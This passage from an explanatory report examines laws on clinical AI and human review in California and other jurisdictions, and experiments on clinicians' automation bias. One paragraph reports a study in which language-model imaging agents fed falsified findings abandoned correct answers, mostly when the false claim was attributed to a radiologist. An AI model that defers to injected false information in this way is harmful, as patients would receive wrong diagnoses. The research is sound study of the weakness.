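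Santangelo and colleagues think good practice should go beyond these rules. They want patients to be able to request an assessment by humans alone, and they advise clinicians who disagree with an AI system to seek a second human opinion if there is time. The advice to clinicians would not apply in the knee patient's case, because her surgeon agrees with the software.

### California's new law and the clause it lost

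On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1979, a law on AI in health care that the state's nurses' association sponsored. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). An earlier version would have required much more of hospitals.

The bill originally banned the use of AI to replace the judgement of licensed professionals. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee changed that ban into a duty to ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on the output of a decision support system. The April 2026 version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), contained this duty and also required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on the software's output.

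The California Hospital Association opposed the bill, arguing that it would make hospitals legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. It also said hospitals would have to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on tools that sort and display patient records, which hospitals need to meet the state's data-sharing rules.

In July the Senate removed the "based solely" clause and softened the other one, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", but it does not define reasonable steps.

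The change of verb matters because a surgeon who accepts every recommendation unread still has the ability to judge independently, even without using it. Santangelo and colleagues warn that a nominal power to override software is not enough if staffing, time pressure or screen design makes critical review unrealistic. A strict regulator could treat adequate time as one of the reasonable steps, but the wording could easily allow a hospital to comply just by writing a policy.

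The hospitals' objection was reasonable, because an administrator cannot know how a surgeon reasoned. But the legislature could have required hospitals to withhold the software's answer until the surgeon had entered a provisional plan, which would not have required them to certify the surgeon's reasoning.

The deleted clause would not have given the knee patient a second opinion either, because her own surgeon could have satisfied it by examining her and thinking the matter through. Its deletion therefore matters less to her than its supporters might suppose, though the clause would have made it more likely that the first opinion was really the surgeon's.

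AB 1979 is stricter about autonomous systems. It bars hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A California clinic probably could not copy the stage of the Utah acne service in which software sends a prescription and a physician reviews it days later. Eye screening is less clear, because a clinic might argue that the software refers patients rather than diagnosing them.

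Physicians who break the rules answer to their medical board, and a licensing board can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The new section does not give patients a right to request anything. Companies that market health chatbots to consumers must also meet the state's medical confidentiality rules, which protect what patients type but do not improve the advice.

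An earlier law, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), requires messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human if generative AI wrote them. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Here too, a clinician's involvement removes a protection, although the clinician may have spent only a few seconds reading. SB 503, a bill introduced in 2025, deals with bias in decision support tools and would not give patients a second assessment.

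### Federal rules and other states

The United States has no general federal law on AI in medicine. By the end of 2025, 21 states had a total of 33 laws on AI in health care (Mondaq, 2026). Some of these laws may not last, because a December 2025 White House order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software needs its review. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, provided the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so a program that reads the knee patient's X-rays is a device. According to Mondaq's summary of the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support, AI products that directly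 influence clinical judgement or patient management will probably need FDA review or clearance. The independent review in the statute is done by the clinician using the software, and it does not give the patient access to another clinician.

Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a discussion draft of a wider law, the PATIENT AI Act, and invited comments until 1 December 2026. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that it would divide oversight of AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, and create a way to pay for AI tools. The draft has no legal force, and none of those provisions would pay for a second opinion.

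The states are moving in different directions:

- **Illinois** prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or producing treatment plans in behavioural health unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. The patient's own therapist can do this.
- **Iowa** has considered a bill, HSB 766, to license providers of autonomous AI that can diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision. House lawmakers advanced it in March 2026, as Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports. An association of independent physicians opposed it and wanted a trained human to act as a safety check.
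- **Pennsylvania** has a bill, HB 1925, that would require a human decision-maker for critical clinical decisions. By May 2026 it had left committee and was waiting for a vote in the House, according to WPXI's *Allegheny County representative pushing for law to rein in AI*.

If Iowa's bill became law, some patients could receive a diagnosis and a prescription with no clinician involved, so any human opinion they then sought would be their first. Pennsylvania's bill would require a human to make the initial decision, but patients who wanted a second opinion would have to find one themselves.

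American lawmakers have written stronger requirements for independent assessment in insurance than in treatment. California bars health plans from basing decisions about medical necessity solely on AI. In Congress, the Doctors Not AI Act, introduced on 1 September 2026, would require a licensed clinician with relevant expertise to assess the patient's case independently before an insurer could deny care as medically unnecessary. The insurer would also have to tell the patient if it used AI in the decision. The bill would require nothing when a clinic's software recommends an operation such as a knee replacement, although an unnecessary knee replacement is harder to undo than a denial of coverage.

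### Older rights to a second opinion

Germany comes closest to what Ploug and Holm want. Under section 27b of the fifth book of its Social Code, people with public health insurance can obtain an independent second opinion before certain planned operations. The law targets operations that surgeons may be recommending too often. A committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers keeps the list of eligible operations, which includes hysterectomy, some spinal operations and knee replacement.

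The doctor who recommends a listed operation must tell the patient about the right to a second opinion, normally at least ten days before the planned date, and point her to qualified advisers. The patient can have copies of the records the adviser needs. The doctor or institution due to perform the operation cannot give the second opinion. The insurer pays for the consultation and for compiling the records.

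The right depends on the operation, so the knee patient would qualify whether the surgeon had relied entirely on AI software or the clinic had none. She would not have to prove anything about automation bias, which makes the German rule much easier to use than Article 22. A patient with an AI-recommended drug, or an operation not on the list, would have to use Germany's general freedom to consult another doctor, which comes with neither the duty to inform her nor the special procedure.

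The German scheme separates the adviser from the surgeon who would operate, but not from the software, because the records the patient brings may include its recommendation. Whether the advisers reach different conclusions from the first surgeons has to be judged from the evidence on second opinions.

Romania's 2003 patients' rights law also gives patients a general right to ask for and obtain another medical opinion, and a 2026 law deals with second opinions for insured patients. The general right should cover advice that a doctor based on AI, since it does not depend on the doctor's method. It fits less well when an autonomous system gave the advice, because the patient has not yet had a first medical opinion.

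Insurance rules have a similar effect in parts of the United States. Section 1383.15 of California's Health and Safety Code requires many health plans to provide or authorise a second opinion when a member asks for one. The reasons it lists include doubts about whether recommended surgery is reasonable or necessary. AI is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and the knee patient's doubt about surgery is enough by itself. The plan pays, apart from her usual co-payment. If the original advice came from a specialist, she can choose another specialist in the plan's network, but if it came from her primary care physician, the second opinion may come from the same physician organisation, which could well use the same software.

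Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, helps pay for a second opinion before non-emergency surgery, and for a third if the first two differ. The knee patient, at 61, is probably too young for Medicare.

These older rights give the knee patient more than any of the AI laws do. But like Ploug and Holm's proposal, they do little for a patient who suspects nothing. Germany reduces this problem by requiring the surgeon to tell the patient about the right to a second opinion. However, the surgeon does not have to say that software proposed the operation, so the patient may decline a second opinion she would have wanted had she known.

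### The United Kingdom

Patients in the United Kingdom have no legal right to a second opinion from the National Health Service (NHS). They can ask for one, and the NHS says a health professional will rarely refuse. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, requires them to respect a patient's right to seek a second opinion. This rule forbids the knee patient's surgeon from obstructing her, but it does not oblige anyone to find her an appointment.

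Under Martha's Rule, inpatients in English hospitals and their families can call for an urgent review by a different team at any hour if they are worried that the patient is getting worse. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died in 2021 after hospital staff failed to act on her family's concerns about sepsis. It is NHS policy, not statute, and it applies whether or not software has classed the patient as stable. It does not cover decisions about planned treatment, such as a knee replacement.

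Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions. Under the new provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute a test that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. People subject to a significant automated decision can still make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention from the controller. For an NHS patient, the controller will usually be the hospital or practice that made the decision.

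The table compares what each system offers a patient whose treatment recommendation came partly or wholly from AI.

| Jurisdiction | Disclosure of AI | Human review | Independent second opinion | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | For direct interaction with AI and for fully automated decisions | By the organisation responsible, if the decision was fully automated | No EU-wide right | Left to national systems |
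| Italy | Whenever AI is used in the patient's care | A doctor makes the decision | None under the AI law | No provision in the AI law |
| Germany | EU rules | EU rules | Yes, for listed operations | Public health insurer |
| Romania | EU rules | EU rules | A general right to another medical opinion | The 2026 law concerns insured patients |
| California | On AI-written clinical messages that no professional has reviewed | A professional must retain the ability to judge independently, from January 2027 | Through many health plans, with or without AI | The plan, apart from a co-payment |
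| US federal law | No general duty to tell patients | No general right | Medicare covers one before non-emergency surgery | Medicare and the patient |
| United Kingdom | For significant automated decisions | By the organisation responsible, if no human was meaningfully involved | No legal right, but patients can ask | The NHS if it agrees, otherwise the patient |

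## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

Most of the newer laws on AI rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. For the knee patient, that works only if a surgeon usually notices when a recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested how often doctors notice by giving them cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. The results also matter for second opinions, because an adviser who reads the software's recommendation before judging the case is in the same position as these doctors.

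### How researchers measure the effect

In the basic design, doctors judge a series of cases, each with a suggestion on the screen. The experimenters make some suggestions wrong but do not tell the doctors which ones. The simplest measure is accuracy under wrong advice, which is the share of cases with wrong suggestions that the doctors still get right.

That figure needs a comparison, because the doctors might have got some of the cases wrong without the advice. Ideally, the same doctors also judge the same cases without advice. Some experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice instead, which produces a larger gap than a comparison with no advice, because correct advice usually helps.

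In a negative consultation, a doctor changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. To count these cases, researchers need to know what the doctor thought without the advice. Some researchers use a looser measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counts automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, although some of those trainees might have made the same mistake alone.

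When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI system estimates 60%, and the pathologist then revises the estimate to 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. A negative weight means that they moved away from it.

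A weight of 0.5 means moving halfway towards the advice, which is sensible if the adviser is about as good as the pathologist and has worked independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, which is often too little. Weight of advice therefore measures influence, and whether the influence does harm depends on how good the advice is.

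### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The largest effect comes from an experiment with mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what happens next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

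| Radiologists | Right answers when the suggestion was correct | Right answers when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of experience on average, but they still misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more worrying than it was. Such a mistake could lead to further tests on a healthy woman.

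Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with unaided reading, so the fall from about 80% to 20% can't all be attributed to wrong advice. If the inexperienced group would have got 65% of the cases right without any suggestion, for example, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 45 points. The radiologists also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying what they saw.

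In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without it. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 19 times both with and without the AI.

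The inexperienced readers' 40-point drop is good evidence that wrong advice itself does harm. The result for the most experienced readers is more encouraging than Dratsch's, but 30 readings in each condition are too few to conclude that senior doctors are immune to wrong advice.

AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Sánchez treats this as preliminary evidence because the study was small and its researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

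### Doctors who consult a chatbot

Reading an image differs from working out a diagnosis from a patient's history, where a chatbot may give reasons for its answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied this second kind of task with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

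Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the chatbot's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses and the reasoning.

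The group that received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group that received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The 14 points probably understate the loss in the cases with errors. If the score averages all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the physicians would have lost an average of about 28 points on the three with errors.

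ChatGPT-4o is well behind today's models, but that matters little because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A more important limit is that every physician had taken the course. As Sánchez points out, the trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but not whether training reduced it. No group worked without the chatbot, so the trial compares good advice with partly bad advice.

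Experience may protect doctors from wrong advice in this kind of task too, though the evidence is weak. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians the records of four children each. For two of the children, the clinicians had support from software that highlights signs of autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%. The reported percentages imply that the trainees' result comes from only four decisions. The fully trained clinicians also did slightly better when the software was wrong than when it was right, so chance probably had a large effect on these numbers.

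Doctors can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes an American trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources alone scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from the model, but a doctor who accepted everything it suggested would have scored much higher. The two trials suggest that physicians struggle to tell good advice from bad, which is a different weakness from trusting software too much.

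### Pathologists and a working AI system's own mistakes

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system instead of planting errors. They recruited 28 people who assess tissue samples professionally. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

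The researchers had trained the AI system on one collection of breast cancer images and also used it on images from two others. Software often performs unevenly on unfamiliar data, and about half of this system's readings were highly accurate while the rest contained substantial errors.

On average, the AI system helped. The participants' mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

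To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value. A common method of DNA sequencing needs at least that percentage. If a sample falls below it and a pathologist overestimates its proportion of tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The participants made 560 estimates with the AI system. In 67 of them, they switched from their own side of the line to the AI system's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, so about 7% of the estimates were negative consultations. Because the estimates became more accurate on average, a health service that looked only at average accuracy would miss that these switches did more harm than good.

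Some of the 38 may have had little to do with the AI system. A pathologist who judges a sample to be 24% tumour one week might well judge it to be 27% a fortnight later, and no group repeated the task without the AI system to show how often that happens. But the count also misses some of the system's influence, because a pathologist whose estimate the software moved from 40% to 60% stays above the 25% line and does not count as misled.

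Participants made 19 negative consultations in each condition, with and without the countdown, but their mean error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points, compared with 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues think that hurried participants relied more on the AI system, which fits the rise in the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54. They add that a 10-second timer poorly imitates the pressure in a hospital, which comes from a long list of samples.

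The average weight of advice across all the images was 0.51. To keep every value between 0 and 1, the researchers used a variant of the usual formula that ignores the direction of a change. In the earlier example, a pathologist who moved from 40% to 45%, towards the AI system's 60%, would score 0.25, and so would one who moved away from it, from 40% to 30%. A separate statistical model that takes direction into account gave the AI system's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate 0.55.

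Even this model may exaggerate the AI system's influence. Because the pathologist and the AI system were looking at the same cells, a pathologist could move closer to the AI system's estimate by looking more carefully the second time, without deferring to it. But Rosbach and colleagues found that participants also moved towards the AI system's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own first one, which is harder to explain by a more careful second look.

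More experienced participants relied less on the AI system, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. Participants who were more confident while using the AI system relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when the AI system was available. If the knee patient's surgeon sounds sure after seeing the software's recommendation, that is therefore not very reassuring, because the surgeon may be sure because of the recommendation.

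### Why 7% and 60 points can both be right

The 7% from Rosbach's experiment looks reassuring beside the 60-point fall among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, and it agrees with older research. Rosbach and colleagues report that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found negative consultation rates of 6% to 11% in several medical fields. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* mentions a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions in 6% of cases to follow a computerised diagnostic system.

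An older estimate is that wrong advice from decision support software makes an incorrect decision 26% more likely. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, though it may come from Goddard's earlier review of the same subject. If the 26% is a relative increase, doctors who would make 20 wrong decisions in 100 without the software would make about 25 with its wrong advice, an increase of about 5 percentage points rather than 26.

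Most of the gap between Rosbach's result and Dratsch's comes from counting different sets of decisions. Rosbach's 7% is a share of all decisions, whereas Dratsch's figures for wrong suggestions exclude cases where the AI system was right.

The same behaviour can produce both numbers. Suppose doctors judge 100 cases and the AI system is wrong in 10 of them. Working alone, the doctors would get 8 of those 10 right. With the wrong advice, they get only 2 right. Their accuracy on those cases falls from 80% to 20%, a loss of 60 percentage points. But there are only 6 negative consultations in 100 decisions, a rate of 6%.

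Dratsch's results can be converted in the same way if we assume that, without any suggestions, the radiologists would have read the 12 mammograms that came with wrong ones as well as they read the other 28. Negative consultations would then make up about 18% of the inexperienced group's decisions and about 11% of the very experienced group's. The 11% is at the top of Goddard's range and not far from Rosbach's 7%. Both percentages are probably too high, because correct suggestions helped the radiologists read the other 28.

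The remaining difference could have several causes:

- **Experience.** More than half of Rosbach's participants had over 15 years of experience, and only 5 of Dratsch's 27 radiologists were in the very experienced group.
- **Trust.** Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the software.
- **Difficulty.** Doctors are easier to mislead on cases where they are already unsure. A wrong suggestion about an obvious fracture would probably persuade nobody.
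- **The number of wrong suggestions.** Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set. It is not clear how often Rosbach's AI system was on the wrong side of the 25% line. If it was wrong for 4 of the 20 images, the participants saw 112 wrong classifications and the 38 negative consultations were a third of them.

How patients fare overall depends heavily on the software's error rate. When 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study got about 62% of the main set right. If they had behaved the same way with software that was wrong in 5% of cases, they would have got about 77% right, even though they would still have missed four out of five of the software's errors.

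A hospital deciding whether to buy a system should care most about that overall accuracy. The knee patient needs to know how likely the software is to be wrong about someone like her, and how likely her surgeon is to notice the error. Experiments on automation bias can help only with the second question.

### Whether doctors learn from what happens to their patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a bad system once they see its results. They recruited physicians online and had them imagine treating an invented disease with an experimental drug. In the first experiment, which 105 physicians completed properly, each saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half barely sensitive.

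The labels did not predict whether the drug would help, since in each group 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Physicians learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so those who tried the drug often enough in both groups could have discovered this.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled barely sensitive. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100, on which the right answer was 50 for both. Their average rating was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for those labelled barely sensitive. The labels led them to overrate the drug for the first group, while their rating for the second, which they had undertreated, was almost exactly right.

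In a clinic, the worthless labels would have harmed patients. At the rates in the experiment, a physician would give the drug to about 10 fewer of the 30 patients labelled barely sensitive, and about 5 patients who would otherwise have recovered would stay ill.

In the second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, but the physicians still generally trusted the labels and failed to realise this.

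Vinas and colleagues suspect that the labels affect which outcomes doctors see. A physician who rarely treats patients labelled barely sensitive sees few of them recover, which seems to confirm the label. In the first experiment, physicians who gave those patients more doses also rated the drug as more effective for them, although this correlation cannot prove the explanation.

The same thing could happen in an orthopaedic clinic. A surgeon who never operates on patients the software rates as poor candidates will not find out that some of them would have done well. The knee patient's case is easier in one respect, because a surgeon can see how patients fare after operations the software recommended. But many of those patients might have improved without surgery, and the surgeon will not see that.

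The experiment's design makes the physicians' trust in the label look more foolish than it was. They had no medical history, examination or test result to compare with it, and nobody had told them to check it, so it was reasonable to start by using it. Surprisingly, though, on average they had still not corrected the mistake after 60 patients with immediate results.

### Whether the problem is AI or advice

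Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have argued that wrong information misleads clinicians whatever its source. On that view, a wrong note from a colleague would have done about as much damage in these experiments as a wrong suggestion from software. The results do not prove that AI misleads doctors more than other sources of wrong information would.

The best evidence for their interpretation is an experiment that varied only the stated source of the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came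 from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they still followed it.

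That last finding makes it harder to rely on a doctor's stated scepticism. A surgeon may sincerely tell the knee patient that she has a low opinion of the software and still be swayed by it.

Gaube and colleagues also found that 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Chance alone could produce a similar split, because each participant received only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each one, about 25% would fail both times and 25% would succeed both times. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a doctor who resists one wrong suggestion will resist the next, or that patients should look for doctors who are less gullible.

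The harm from wrong advice also depended on where the abnormality was on the X-ray. It was greatest in places that readers are known to overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. If the software misses an abnormality in one of these places, the doctor is likely to miss it too.

An experiment with two wrong suggestions per person could easily have missed a small difference between AI and human advice. The source of the advice also appears to matter sometimes. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI and came with a mark on the X-ray. They also rated AI advice above human advice, whereas the radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated human advice higher.

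Results on weight of advice point in the same direction. Rosbach and colleagues contrast a typical 30% for advice in general with about 45% in an experiment on algorithmic advice and 54% among general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. These numbers come from different people doing different tasks, so they only weakly suggest that doctors give software more weight than they give colleagues.

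The experiment with the worthless labels somewhat supports the simpler reading. In an earlier version with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues did not present the labels as AI-generated, and the participants made the same mistake.

Wrong advice also misleads AI systems, which matters if a second AI system is to check the first. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four language models yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The model that best resisted false findings from an image-analysis tool gave up a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases. It gave up 10 of 13 when the finding was instead a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The two versions differed in format as well as source, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the difference. Whatever the reason, an AI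 system that has read the first surgeon's letter may not give an independent opinion.

Current evidence suggests that most of the harm comes from clinicians seeing wrong advice before they make up their minds, and a smaller, uncertain part from the advice coming from AI. This is another reason not to limit the right to a second opinion to treatment recommended by AI. It is also another reason to withhold the first surgeon's conclusion, as well as the software's, from whoever gives the second opinion, since surgeons can sway their colleagues without any software.

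### From the experiment to the clinic

None of the doctors in these experiments could examine a patient or order another scan. The knee patient's surgeon can do both, and doing so should make errors easier to catch. An experiment with a fixed set of images cannot show whether doctors stop looking for more information.

The participants also knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that some may have taken less care than they would at work. Gaube and colleagues raise the same concern about their online test, though they note that some participants got every case right. Clinicians at work also face interruptions and long lists of patients, which are absent from a quiet session at a computer.

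Planted errors may not resemble real ones. A researcher can choose an error that a careful doctor ought to spot, whereas real software may fail on the cases that doctors find difficult. Doctors may also behave differently when errors are rare. Sánchez notes that Dratsch's error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Participants who noticed several mistakes may have become suspicious, in which case the experiment understates the problem. A radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row may be less ready for the next wrong one. But a radiologist who has used the same product for years may know where it tends to fail.

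A few older findings suggest that the problem also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* describes research on automatic readings of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

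Roy and colleagues cite a breast-screening study of an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, in which screening was less accurate with the software than without it (0.871 compared with 0.919, where 1 is perfect). In other research they cite, such software helped the weakest readers detect slightly more cancers but led the six best to detect considerably fewer. Experience may not always protect doctors as much as Dratsch's results suggest, because poor advice can reduce the best readers' accuracy the most. Today's software is much better, so these figures don't show how accurate it is, but doctors' habits may have changed less.

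The experiments also recorded only the doctors' answers, not the consequences for patients. A wrong BI-RADS category may lead to an unnecessary biopsy of a healthy breast, or to a cancer being missed for two years. None of the experiments had an independent colleague review the case without seeing the software's suggestion or the first doctor's answer, so they cannot show how many mistakes a second opinion would have caught.

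## Experiments on safeguards against automation bias

The knee patient might not need an outside opinion if her own surgeon could reliably catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tried to help clinicians do that by explaining the software's answers, putting warnings beside them, hiding the doubtful ones, and asking clinicians to judge the case before seeing any answer. A good safeguard has to make clinicians reject wrong advice and still accept correct advice, which is harder than making them more suspicious.

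### Explaining the answer

An explanation might expose a mistake. Suppose the software marked the part of the X-ray that led it to recommend surgery, and the mark fell on the edge of the image instead of the joint. The surgeon would then have a good reason to ignore the recommendation.

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested image-based explanations of AI predictions. Each clinician read nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from systematically biased AI models.

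Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. Biased AI predictions lowered this to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was not biased, clinicians who saw both its predictions and explanations were right 4.4 percentage points more often than without AI.

Marking the evidence behind an AI prediction on an X-ray adds little to clinicians' accuracy, perhaps because they still have to work out whether that evidence supports the diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the regions behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

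Chatbots can explain their advice in words, which a doctor can check against their own medical knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms, with any mistakes left uncorrected.

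| Form of advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They did better partly because they accepted more of the correct advice and partly because the advice itself was better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step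 group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not in the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong.

The result for the list is more surprising, because a list of alternatives would seem to encourage doctors to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options can make a doctor feel that no others are possible. But the evidence for this is thin. The model's leading diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases when it gave a list and in 4 when it reasoned step by step, and some of those 7 cases may have been harder.

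### Explanations for patients and for doctors

Patients also read AI explanations, and they may be easier to mislead. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran parallel experiments with lay people and primary care physicians, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

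The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI system was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs or a written explanation from a language model.

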